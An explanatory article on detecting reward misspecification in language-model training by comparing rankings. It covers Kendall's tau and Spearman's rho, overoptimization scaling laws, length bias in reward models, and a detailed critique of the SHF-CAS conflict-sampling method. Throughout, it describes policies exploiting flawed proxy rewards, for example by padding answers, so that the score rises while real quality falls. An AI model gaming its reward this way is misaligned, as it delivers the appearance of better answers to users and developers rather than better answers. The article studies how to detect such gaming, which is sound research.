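# Rank correlation as a check for reward misspecification during training

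## What is reward misspecification, and which rankings can reveal it?

Reward misspecification is a difference between the score that training maximises and the objective the developers intended, when that difference can change what training produces. In language models, the main case today, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use a substitute score, and the model learns to score higher whether or not its answers improve.

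Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. Some researchers propose checking the substitute score by ranking several responses to one prompt by different standards and looking for disagreement between the rankings. How to interpret a disagreement depends on how the training works.

### How a model learns from preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, this distribution is called a *policy*.

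The standard training process starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection. Developers fine-tune this model on good responses that people wrote to produce the *base policy*. Written demonstrations are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response are recorded together, and the later steps of training use these records.

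A second model, the *reward model*, learns from thousands of such records to give any response a single number. The link between numbers and preferences is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible under this formula. Only the gap between two scores enters the calculation, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 3.9 has no meaning by itself.

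Then comes policy optimisation. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. Left alone, this process would carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores, and there the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and training maximises

average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the base policy)

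The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base policy's. In this role the base policy is also called the *reference policy*. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference policy.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the starting point of a widely used training method. In logarithms, for a response y to a given prompt, it is

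log policy(y) = log base policy(y) + r(y)/β − c

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not the response, so it cancels out in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

A perfectly trained policy can still rank two responses against the reward, because the base policy's probabilities can outweigh a modest difference in score. Suppose the base policy makes response A ten times as likely as response B, while B scores one point higher. With β at 1, the reward multiplies B's odds against A by about 2.7, and A stays ahead. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and B ends up some 2,200 times as likely as A. The order flips when β falls below roughly 0.43. Only the *change* in log-likelihood from base policy to trained policy has to follow the reward's order, and even that holds only at the optimum, which real training approximates.

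### How the reward goes wrong

The score that training maximises is the *proxy reward*. The standard for judging it is a set of *gold preferences*, a trusted ordering of the responses that comes from people or from a stronger model standing in for them. Gold preferences are themselves noisy measurements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

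The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true objective's preference ordering. It covers proxies based on human labels, AI judges' labels and automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code. Comparing rankings is the obvious test for misspecification in this sense, but the definition is slightly too narrow because the optimiser also responds to the size of the gaps between rewards, which a ranking discards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty coefficient β, so two reward models that agree on the order of every pair can still produce different policies.

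Length is the best-documented example of a proxy going wrong. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and the reward rose too. They then grouped answers by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained; the rest came from the shift to longer answers. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% remained, so the effect varies considerably by task. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a longer target length. A simulated judge preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judge itself may have favored long answers.

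Length is an awkward case because rewarding it is partly legitimate, since a longer answer often does contain more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to correlate with it in the preference data. Its appendix works through a small case in which the reward looks predictive during reward-model training, but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable answers.

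Developers know about the length problem, but it persists in a different form. The report on *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a reasoning model, describes reward models that favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and metrics designed to detect when the policy exploited this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded. All five showed a significant length effect. The oldest design favoured padding. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised padding so much that a short wrong answer could outscore a long right one. Penalising length directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward during training, responses got shorter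 as intended, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

### Overoptimization

A flawed proxy can be useful early in training, when the responses it scores higher are usually better. *Overoptimization* happens later, when the proxy reward keeps rising while quality as measured by the gold standard falls.

Measuring this with human judges would cost a great deal, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a substitute for them. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) played the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers could then optimise against a proxy as hard as they liked and read off the gold score at every stage. It rose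 and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward, the gold score fitted a simple curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants for the particular proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. The curve for reinforcement learning had a different form but also rose and then fell.

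More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. Their theory also implies that the safe distance from the base policy, measured as KL divergence, should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

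The developer of a real model sees the proxy curve but not the gold one. The proxy curve keeps rising after the gold curve starts to fall, so the developer needs some other signal to detect the decline.

### Three orderings of the same responses

Take one prompt and a handful of responses to it. The policy's likelihoods put them in one order, the proxy reward in another, and the gold preferences in a third. Three orderings allow three pairings:

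| Comparison | Needs gold labels? | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy likelihood with proxy reward | No | Does the reward pull against the order the policy already has? |
| Proxy reward with gold preferences | Yes | Does the reward order responses as people do? |
| Policy likelihood with gold preferences | Yes | Does the policy give better responses the higher likelihood? |

The simplest way to compare the proxy's or the policy's ranking with gold preferences is to count the pairs on which they agree. *Reward accuracy* is the share of gold preferences in which the proxy scores the preferred response higher, and *policy ranking accuracy* is the share in which the policy gives that response the higher likelihood. Rank statistics such as Kendall's tau extend this counting to whole lists of responses.

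The orderings can differ a lot. Stiennon and colleagues tested how well several measures predicted human choices between summaries from their trained models. Their reward models matched the human choice 62% of the time. The log-likelihood of a summary under the model before reward training matched it 50% of the time or less, which is no better than chance.

Suppose people rank a short correct answer first, a padded correct answer second and an even longer wrong answer last. The policy's likelihoods give the same order, but a reward that favours length gives the reverse. Comparing both rankings with the gold labels shows that the reward is wrong. Without those labels, we can see only that the policy and the reward completely disagree, which would also happen if a sound reward were correcting a bad habit of the policy. If the policy also favoured long answers, it would agree with the reward,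 and comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) work around the first of these ambiguities. They compare the base policy's likelihoods with the proxy reward and send the cases where the two conflict strongly for outside labelling, without first deciding which side is wrong. They argue that strong conflict often marks places where both models lack the relevant knowledge.

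### The claim that agreement gives a warning

The proposal examined here is that low or falling agreement between these orderings warns of a reward error *before* the damage is visible, which goes further than finding errors in a finished reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a closely related check, which is to compute the correlation between reward and independent task metrics across evaluation runs and treat a low or unstable value as "a warning sign". It also cautions that a high value is not sufficient, because the correlation may hold in normal conditions and fail under stress.

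An early signal is useful because it can reveal a failure before the reward drops. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one set of training runs in which the model began taking erratic numbers of turns per task about fifteen steps before its reward dropped. That signal was a count of turns rather than a ranking, and the failure was a collapse, in which the reward eventually falls. In overoptimization the reward may never fall, so the need for a separate signal is greater.

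Comparing likelihoods with rewards requires no labels, so a developer could do it at every stage of training. However, it is the only pairing that contains no direct information about what people want. The pairings with gold preferences do contain this information, but they need new judgements of the responses the policy is currently producing, because old labels may not be very informative about them.

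The results of Stiennon and colleagues link disagreement between a reward model and human preferences to damage, but they don't show that the disagreement comes first. Under heavy optimisation, their reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences", but they describe that reversal as the late stage of a decline, after the labellers' ratings had already fallen behind the reward model's predictions.

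## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

The usual statistics for comparing two rankings are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Tau depends on how many pairs of items the rankings order differently, while rho depends on how far apart each item's positions are in the two rankings.

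### Counting pairs

Suppose trusted judges rank five responses to a prompt, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D, E, and the proxy reward ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Five responses make ten pairs. A pair is *concordant* if both rankings put the same response ahead and *discordant* if they don't. Here the pairs A and B, and D and E, are discordant, and the other eight are concordant.

The *Kendall distance* is simply the number of discordant pairs, which is 2. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Kendall's tau puts the same count on a fixed scale:

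tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

N responses form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* entry traces the statistic to Gustav Fechner and others around 1900; Maurice Kendall rediscovered it in 1938.

The share of pairs on which the rankings agree is 80%. Without ties, every pair that isn't concordant is discordant, so tau is the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement, and

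pairwise agreement = (tau + 1) / 2

Reward accuracy and policy ranking accuracy are both shares of this kind, so the formula converts them to tau and back. Tau tends to look worse than the accuracy it is converted from. For the OpenAI summaries, the reward models' 62% accuracy corresponds to a tau of 0.24, and the hired labellers' 77% agreement with the researchers corresponds to a tau of 0.54. A tau near 0.5 can therefore be about as good as the human labels allow.

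The same conversion works when one of the rankings is by a suspect feature. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a tau of 0.42 between a reward model's scores and the lengths of the responses. If ties are rare, the longer of two responses scored higher about 71% of the time. Their redesigned reward model lowered this tau to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

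Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation, also called Pearson's correlation, applied to ranks instead of raw scores. Without ties it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (N(N² − 1))

In the example, A, B, D and E are each one place out, so the sum is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. It matches the 80% agreement only by coincidence. If the proxy's order were B, C, A, D, E, two pairs would still be discordant and tau would still be 0.6. But A would be two places out, and because rho squares the differences, the sum would rise to 6 and rho would fall to 0.7. Swapping the two best responses lowers each statistic by the same amount as swapping the two worst.

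Tau can be computed from separate pairs of responses, whereas rho requires a rank for every response. This gives tau a practical advantage for checking rewards, because gold preferences often come as pairs rather than complete rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses tau to compare a reward with a person's preferences on whichever pairs that person has judged.

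### Changing the scores without changing the order

Any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards, such as adding 10, doubling or taking exponentials, preserves the order of the responses and so leaves tau and rho unchanged. Ranking responses by likelihood therefore gives the same order as ranking them by log-likelihood. Dividing each log-likelihood by the length of the response can change the order, because lengths vary. For example, a 10-token response with a log-likelihood of −20 ranks above a 30-token response at −30, but ranks below it per token (−2 against −1).

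Rank statistics are resistant to outliers because they don't depend on scale. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, study how well automatic metrics for machine translation agree with human ratings, which is nearly the same problem as checking a reward model. In one of their examples, adding a single extreme point to noisy data gives a Pearson correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for tau.

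Muslimani and colleagues require this invariance because a check should give functionally equivalent rewards the same grade. That is reasonable where rescaling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But under a KL penalty, rescaling changes the best policy, and no rank statistic can detect the difference.

Pair-counting measures also penalize reversing two nearly equal responses as much as reversing an excellent one and a terrible one. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) propose a measure that accounts for the size of each difference. They take all the score differences between translations of the same sentence and compute one Pearson correlation over the full set. To test it, they built artificial metrics that each detected one kind of translation error perfectly. The grades their method gave these metrics followed how severely annotators weighted each kind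 of error (a rho of 0.74), while the grades from a pair-counting measure mostly did not (0.30). However, one extreme score can distort the result.

### Ties and repeated responses

Two responses tie when they get the same score. Tau-b is the standard correction:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + Y))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, X is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both rankings are excluded. With no ties, tau-b equals tau.

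Ties are common when scores are coarse. In the English-to-German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, human scores tied on 53% of pairs of translations, mostly because both translations were free of errors. A scorer based on GPT-4 tied on about 70% of pairs, while a metric with continuous scores tied on less than 1%.

Pass/fail rewards, such as unit tests for code, produce many ties, which make tau-b depend on the pass rate even when the reward makes no mistakes. Suppose eight responses have a strict gold order and a flawless test passes the best four. There are 16 concordant pairs, no discordant ones and 12 pairs tied only by the test, so tau-b is 16/√(28 × 16), or about 0.76. If the policy improves until the test passes seven of the eight, tau-b drops to 0.5, although the test is still flawless. It therefore helps to plot the pass rate next to tau-b when tracking such a reward through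 a training run.

Tau-b also gives no credit for correctly scoring two responses as equal. Deutsch and colleagues construct a case in which the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one pair wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so it scores the four equal translations differently. Their tau-b values are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. They prefer to count a pair as correct if both rankings order it the same way or both tie it, which gives the two metrics 93% and 60%. A continuous reward almost never ties exactly, so this count needs a threshold below which a gap counts as a tie. The best threshold differed between two years of Chinese-to-English data with different shares of ties.

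The worst problem with tau-b is that it is undefined (zero divided by zero) when every response to a prompt gets the same score. Such prompts are usually left out of the average, which can be misleading. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, a metric with many ties had an average tau-b of 0.281, ahead of a rival's 0.270, but its average covered 773 sentences and the rival's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, the rival scored 0.296. With a pass/fail reward, the prompts left out are those where every response passes or every response fails, and their number changes as the policy improves. Counting them as zero would penalise a reward that correctly ties equally good responses. It is safest to report how many prompts were left out and to compare rewards only on prompts where tau-b is defined for all of them.

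Identical samples cause a less obvious distortion. Suppose a policy produces eight responses and five are the same text. Ten of the 28 pairs compare that text with itself. Another 15 are the same three comparisons, each repeated five times, which leaves only three other pairs. A measure that rewards correct ties automatically counts ten successes, while tau-b depends mostly on how the repeated text compares with the others. Keeping one copy of each text avoids both effects and shows that there are only four distinct responses. Keeping the copies makes sense only if the aim is to weight responses by how often the policy produces them.

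### How much one prompt can reveal

A tau of 0.6 on five responses is weak evidence that the reward tracks the gold order. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, judged significance by comparing a given ranking with all possible rankings. Five responses have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them have two or fewer discordant pairs, which means a tau of at least 0.6. A reward that assigned random numbers would therefore reach 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time.

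For larger N there is a formula for the spread, and Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, give a short proof. Go through the responses in gold order and, for each one, count how many earlier responses the proxy ranks below it. These counts add up to the number of discordant pairs. If the rankings are unrelated, the count for the j-th response is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to j − 1, whatever the earlier counts were, so its variance is (j² − 1)/12. Adding the variances and converting to tau gives

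standard deviation of tau = √(2(2N + 5) / (9N(N − 1)))

For eight untied responses, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.29 under chance. Chance produces an average of 14 discordant pairs out of 28, with a standard deviation of about four, so a worthless reward can easily have a tau of 0.3 on one prompt. Rho has a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* entry, which is 0.38 for eight responses. Rho's larger standard deviation doesn't make it a weaker test, since the two tests are equivalent in large samples.

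Averaging tau over many prompts greatly reduces its standard error. With 1,000 independent prompts and no true association on any of them, the standard error of the average is 0.29/√1,000, or about 0.009. In practice a reward may do well on some prompts and badly on others, so it is better to divide the observed standard deviation of tau across prompts by √1,000. The result can't be much above 0.03, since tau lies between −1 and 1. Prompts that are near-copies of each other add less information than independent ones. An average tau can also be clearly different from zero and still be useless, since a tau of 0.03 means that the rankings agree on 51.5% of pairs.

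None of this applies to correlations between two quantities tracked during training, such as the average reward and a quality score at successive checkpoints. Each checkpoint starts from the one before, so the values drift and are not independent. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, reports a 2026 proof by Xie and Zhu about two independent random walks, which are paths made of random steps. The tau between their positions has a standard deviation of about 0.33 (a variance of about 0.108) however long the walks are. As the walks get longer, the ordinary significance test becomes almost certain to find a relationship between them, although none exists.

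### Within each prompt or across all of them

There are two ways to get one number from many prompts. One is to compute tau separately for each prompt and average the results. The other is to pool all the responses into one long list and compute a single tau. The answers can have opposite signs, as in this example with three responses to an easy prompt and three to a hard one:

| | Gold scores | Reward P | Reward Q |
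|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Hard prompt | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Average tau within prompts | | −1 | 1 |
| Pooled tau | | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Reward P reverses every comparison within a prompt but correctly scores answers to the easy prompt higher. The nine pairs that cross between prompts outnumber the six within them, so its pooled tau is positive. With four such prompts at different levels of difficulty, it would be 0.64. Reward Q equals the gold score plus 10 points for every answer to the hard prompt. Adding that constant changes no comparison within a prompt but lowers the pooled tau from 1 to −0.2.

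Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, work out the general relationship for rho. With many responses per prompt,

pooled rho ≈ between × √(I₁I₂) + within × √((1 − I₁)(1 − I₂))

"Between" is the rank correlation of the prompts' typical scores, and "within" is the correlation among responses to the same prompt. I₁ and I₂ measure how similar the ranks of two responses to the same prompt tend to be under each of the two scores. If I₁ and I₂ are both 0.5, the pooled value is the plain average of the two correlations, so 0.6 between prompts and −0.6 within them would give zero.

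The effect also occurs with real metrics. Dilanni and Deutsch included one that took only the source sentence as input, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score, regardless of quality. Its pooled Pearson correlation with human scores was still 0.262, which placed it 13th out of 26 metrics. They recorded its correlation within sentences as zero.

For a reward that will train a policy, the relevant number is the average correlation within prompts, because adding a constant to the scores of all of a prompt's responses changes neither Bradley-Terry training nor the optimal policy. A pooled correlation partly measures those constants, which the reward model never learned. The constants do matter when selecting training data from a pool of many prompts, because they affect which prompts' responses are selected. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted from each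 score the reward model's average score for separately generated responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of the pool. The ranking within every prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

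## What does it mean when the policy's likelihoods and the reward disagree?

A disagreement between the policy's likelihoods and the proxy reward doesn't show which is wrong. But Liu and colleagues argue that strong disagreement is a good guide to where a reward needs checking, and they built a training procedure on that idea.

### The argument from shared ignorance

Liu and colleagues treat fine-tuning as merging what the base policy learned from its training text with what the reward model learned from its preference data, both of which have gaps. They argue that strong conflicts between the two models often mark "areas of shared ignorance", where neither has learned enough. Training is risky there because the reward is unreliable and the policy has no sound behavior to fall back on.

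The policy and the reward disagree when the policy assigns a high likelihood to a response that receives a low reward, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues sort their examples into four types, according to the direction of the disagreement and what the models' training data covered. In one example, a user asks how to trick people into military training, and the response advises recruiting only people who understand and consent. The policy gave this harmless answer a relatively high likelihood, but the reward penalised it with a score of −3.69. Neither model's training data included the category of harm involved, endangering national security.

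Disagreement between the policy and the reward model can be modest evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar to both. Suppose that 80% of prompts are familiar and each model orders a pair of responses correctly 90% of the time on them, that both guess on the other 20%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18% of pairs from familiar prompts and 50% of pairs from unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar prompts then produce 41% of all disagreements, about twice their share of prompts.

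However, two models that both rank responses at random should produce unrelated rankings, with a tau near zero. With eight responses per prompt, chance alone gives a tau of −0.57 or lower only about 3% of the time. If near-complete reversals are common, they have a systematic cause, and random ranking is a poor explanation.

### Two scores for conflict

Liu and colleagues measure conflict in two ways. One, the "K-T Distance", compares the two rankings of all the responses to a prompt. Despite the name, it uses the formula for Kendall's tau, so a higher value means more agreement.

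The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) applies to a single response. It puts the reward and the log-likelihood on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean over the responses to the prompt and dividing by its standard deviation. PACS is the gap between the two standardised values:

PACS(y) = | standardised reward of y − standardised log-likelihood of y |

Here is an example with four responses:

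| Response | Log-likelihood | Reward | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 0 | 2.7 |
| B | −30 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −40 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −50 | 3 | 2.7 |

Tau is −0.67, which shows strong conflict but not where it is. PACS shows that it comes from A and D.

The procedure then averages PACS over the prompt, which throws this local information away. In fact the average *square* of PACS is just another correlation. Standardised values have an average square of 1, and the average product of two sets of them is their Pearson correlation, so

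average of PACS² = 1 + 1 − 2 × Pearson = 2 × (1 − Pearson)

In the example, the average squared PACS is 3.6, so the Pearson correlation is −0.8. The correlation alone doesn't determine the average PACS, but that average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so an average above 1.6 requires a Pearson correlation below −0.28. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average PACS is about 1.1 for unrelated rankings and about 1.6 for a complete reversal.

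Standardising also hides the size of the reward differences. A prompt whose rewards differ by hundredths of a point can have the same PACS values as one whose rewards differ by ten points, even though training would barely change the policy's behaviour on the first prompt.

### Sending conflicts for labelling

The training procedure is called Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS). Each round works as follows:

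1. For every training prompt, sample N responses from the base policy and compute tau between likelihood and reward.
2. If tau is below a threshold, compute PACS for each response.
3. If the average PACS is above a second threshold, called δ, add the prompt and all its responses to the conflict set.
4. If the set is larger than the labelling budget, keep the items with the highest average PACS.
5. Collect outside feedback on the set and fine-tune the reward model on it.
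6. Train the policy on the improved reward.

The new policy and reward then replace the old ones, and the process repeats until the budget runs out, no conflicts remain, or it reaches a set number of rounds.

From the second round on, the policy has already trained on the reward, so its likelihoods have moved towards the reward's ranking, including any mistakes in it. If a disagreement disappears, the policy may have learned the reward's error.

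Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on two tasks. For safety, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset covering 19 categories of harm, in which people marked the safer response in each of about 82,000 pairs. The base policy was Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, fine-tuned on seven of the categories. The proxy reward was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on eight categories, only one of which was among the policy's seven, so several categories were new to both models. For helpfulness, they trained the policy on 30% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the reward on another 30%, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

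They sampled eight responses per prompt and ran one round with no limit on labels. The labels came from either GPT-4o or a stronger reward model, which also served as the gold standard for the final scores. No people did the labelling, despite the procedure's name.

One baseline was ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) on the uncorrected proxy. Another was RSO, which samples responses and filters them by the proxy reward. A random baseline used the same number of labelled items as SHF-CAS but chose them at random. These are the average gold rewards, with δ at its highest setting for SHF-CAS and the matching random baseline:

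| Method | Safety (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original proxy | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| Random items, gold-model labels | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| SHF-CAS, gold-model labels | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| Random items, GPT-4o labels | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| SHF-CAS, GPT-4o labels | −3.53 | 3.31 |

SHF-CAS beat random selection in every setting. The GPT-4o rows are more convincing because their labels and final scores come from different models.

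Liu and colleagues also stress that raising δ improves the results while using fewer labels, and they take this as evidence that extreme conflicts are especially informative. But the random baseline also improved as its labelled set shrank by the same amount. With gold-model labels, its safety score improved from 2.27 to −0.64 as δ rose from 1.4 to 1.6, so something other than targeting must have contributed. A fairer measure of targeting is its lead over random selection at the same δ. As δ rose, that lead was 0.68, 0.69 and 2.26 on safety, and 2.11, 1.80 and 2.33 on helpfulness. Targeting clearly helped, but only the result at the highest safety threshold suggests that extreme conflicts are worth more than moderate ones.

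The experiment doesn't establish why labeling conflicts is useful, since labels would help just as much on prompts where the policy was right and only the reward was wrong. The baselines also omit an older way to choose what to label. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) explains that the original 2017 method used several reward models to select comparisons for people to label, choosing those on which the models disagreed most. That method measures uncertainty about the reward without using the policy's likelihoods, so it avoids most of the ambiguities below.

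### The conflict scores after training

Liu and colleagues also report PACS and tau between each *trained* policy and the gold reward. Some of these values are hard to reconcile with the definitions.

On the helpfulness task, PPO has an average PACS of 1.85 and a tau of 0.27. That PACS requires an average Pearson correlation of −0.71 or lower, while that tau means the two rankings agree on about 64% of pairs. Outliers can raise the average PACS while leaving tau positive, but probably not enough to explain these values. Suppose both rankings put seven of eight responses in the same order, and the eighth is an extreme outlier, at the top of one ranking and the bottom of the other. Then tau is 0.5 and the Pearson correlation is close to −1, but the average PACS is only about 1.3.

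The helpfulness values make much more sense as averages of *squared* gaps. A value of 1.85 would then correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.08. The best SHF-CAS run with gold-model labels has a PACS of 0.61, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.70, close to the run's tau of 0.64.

In the safety results with δ at 1.4, SHF-CAS has a PACS of 0.0003, which implies almost perfect agreement, and a tau of 0.0019, which implies none. Squaring doesn't reconcile these values, but ties could explain them. If a policy gives the same refusal eight times, there are no differences to standardise, and software that treats the undefined values as zero would report zero for both scores. The near-zero PACS would then reflect a lack of variety in the responses rather than agreement with the gold reward.

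The sign of tau is also puzzling. The gold model for safety gives lower scores to safer responses, so a policy that has learned to prefer safe responses should have a negative tau with that model. But the safest policies in the table have positive values, 0.34 with gold-model labels and 0.11 with GPT-4o labels. Unless Liu and colleagues reversed the scores first, these policies tend to assign higher likelihoods to less safe responses.

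The paper's discussion of the safety task says that PACS rises and tau falls slightly as δ increases, but its table shows tau rising from 0.0019 to 0.34. The paper interprets the remaining conflict as subtle and low-stakes, "not a failure of the method". That may be true, but the score would then be hard to use as a warning, because a high value would mean dangerous ignorance before training and harmless leftover conflict afterwards.

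### When the reward is right

How much a conflict should lower our trust in the reward depends on how well the policy's likelihoods track quality. Suppose the reward orders 70% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent of the policy's:

| Policy orders correctly | Reward is right when they conflict | Reward is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 70% | 70% |
| 60% of pairs | 61% | 78% |
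| 80% of pairs | 37% | 90% |

If the policy's likelihoods rank outputs no better than chance, a disagreement with the reward gives no information about the reward. This was the case for the OpenAI summaries, where log-likelihood matched human choices half the time or less. If the likelihoods match human choices 60% of the time, the reward is still more likely to be right when the two disagree. The reward is more likely to be wrong only if it is less accurate than the likelihoods, and developers would then have little reason to train on it.

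There is some reason to expect likelihood to track quality, because a model trained on human text gives higher probability to text that resembles it, and people tend to write sensibly. But *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which quality rises with likelihood until roughly the level typical of human writing, and then falls. A sound reward should therefore disagree with the policy's ranking among the most likely responses.

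The policy's likelihoods can disagree with a correct reward even after perfect training, because the base policy's probabilities can outweigh the reward. Suppose two responses have base log-likelihoods of −20 and −30 and rewards of 1 and 3, and the second response is in fact better. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy makes the second response more likely than the first. With β at 0.5, training makes the second response about 55 times likelier relative to the first, but the first is still more likely. Tau for this pair would then show complete disagreement before and after training, even though the reward is correct.

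The same calculation applies if the reward is wrong and the more likely response is better. With β at 0.1, tau on this pair still goes from −1 to 1, so rising agreement during training shows that the policy is fitting the reward, whether or not the reward is good.

### Length

A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each token normally lowers the total, so long responses tend to rank below short ones regardless of quality. Reward models often give higher scores to longer responses, and this difference alone can systematically reverse the order of the two rankings.

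Differences in response length can make likelihood and reward disagree substantially. In *ODIN*, the reward had a tau of 0.42 with length. If the policy had always given shorter responses higher likelihood, the reward's tau with likelihood would have been −0.42. Some of those conflicts would reflect a real bias towards padding and others would be cases where the longer answer deserved to win, but tau can't distinguish the two.

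Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes most of the penalty on length but can introduce a different error. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) measured how predictable short stories were to a language model, at first scoring each story without the prompt that had produced it. Without a prompt, the opening tokens of any text are hard to predict, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. A one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2 nats per token (a nat is a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms), whereas stories from untrained base models averaged about 2 with the prompt included. They fixed the problem by putting the prompt first and averaging over only the story's tokens.

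The total log-likelihood appears in the formula for the optimal policy, so it is the right quantity for predicting which responses training will favour. The per-token average is usually a fairer measure of how natural the writing is for the model. It helps to compute tau with both, and again among responses of similar length. If the conflict disappears when lengths are similar, length was probably the cause.

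### How sampling can reverse the correlation

The choice of responses matters too. Tan and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on a helpfulness reward to generate 50,000 responses to 1,000 prompts under 25 sampling settings. They then compared each response's reward with its log-likelihood under the *base* policy. The rank correlation across individual responses was 0.38, but this pools responses to different prompts, so it may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

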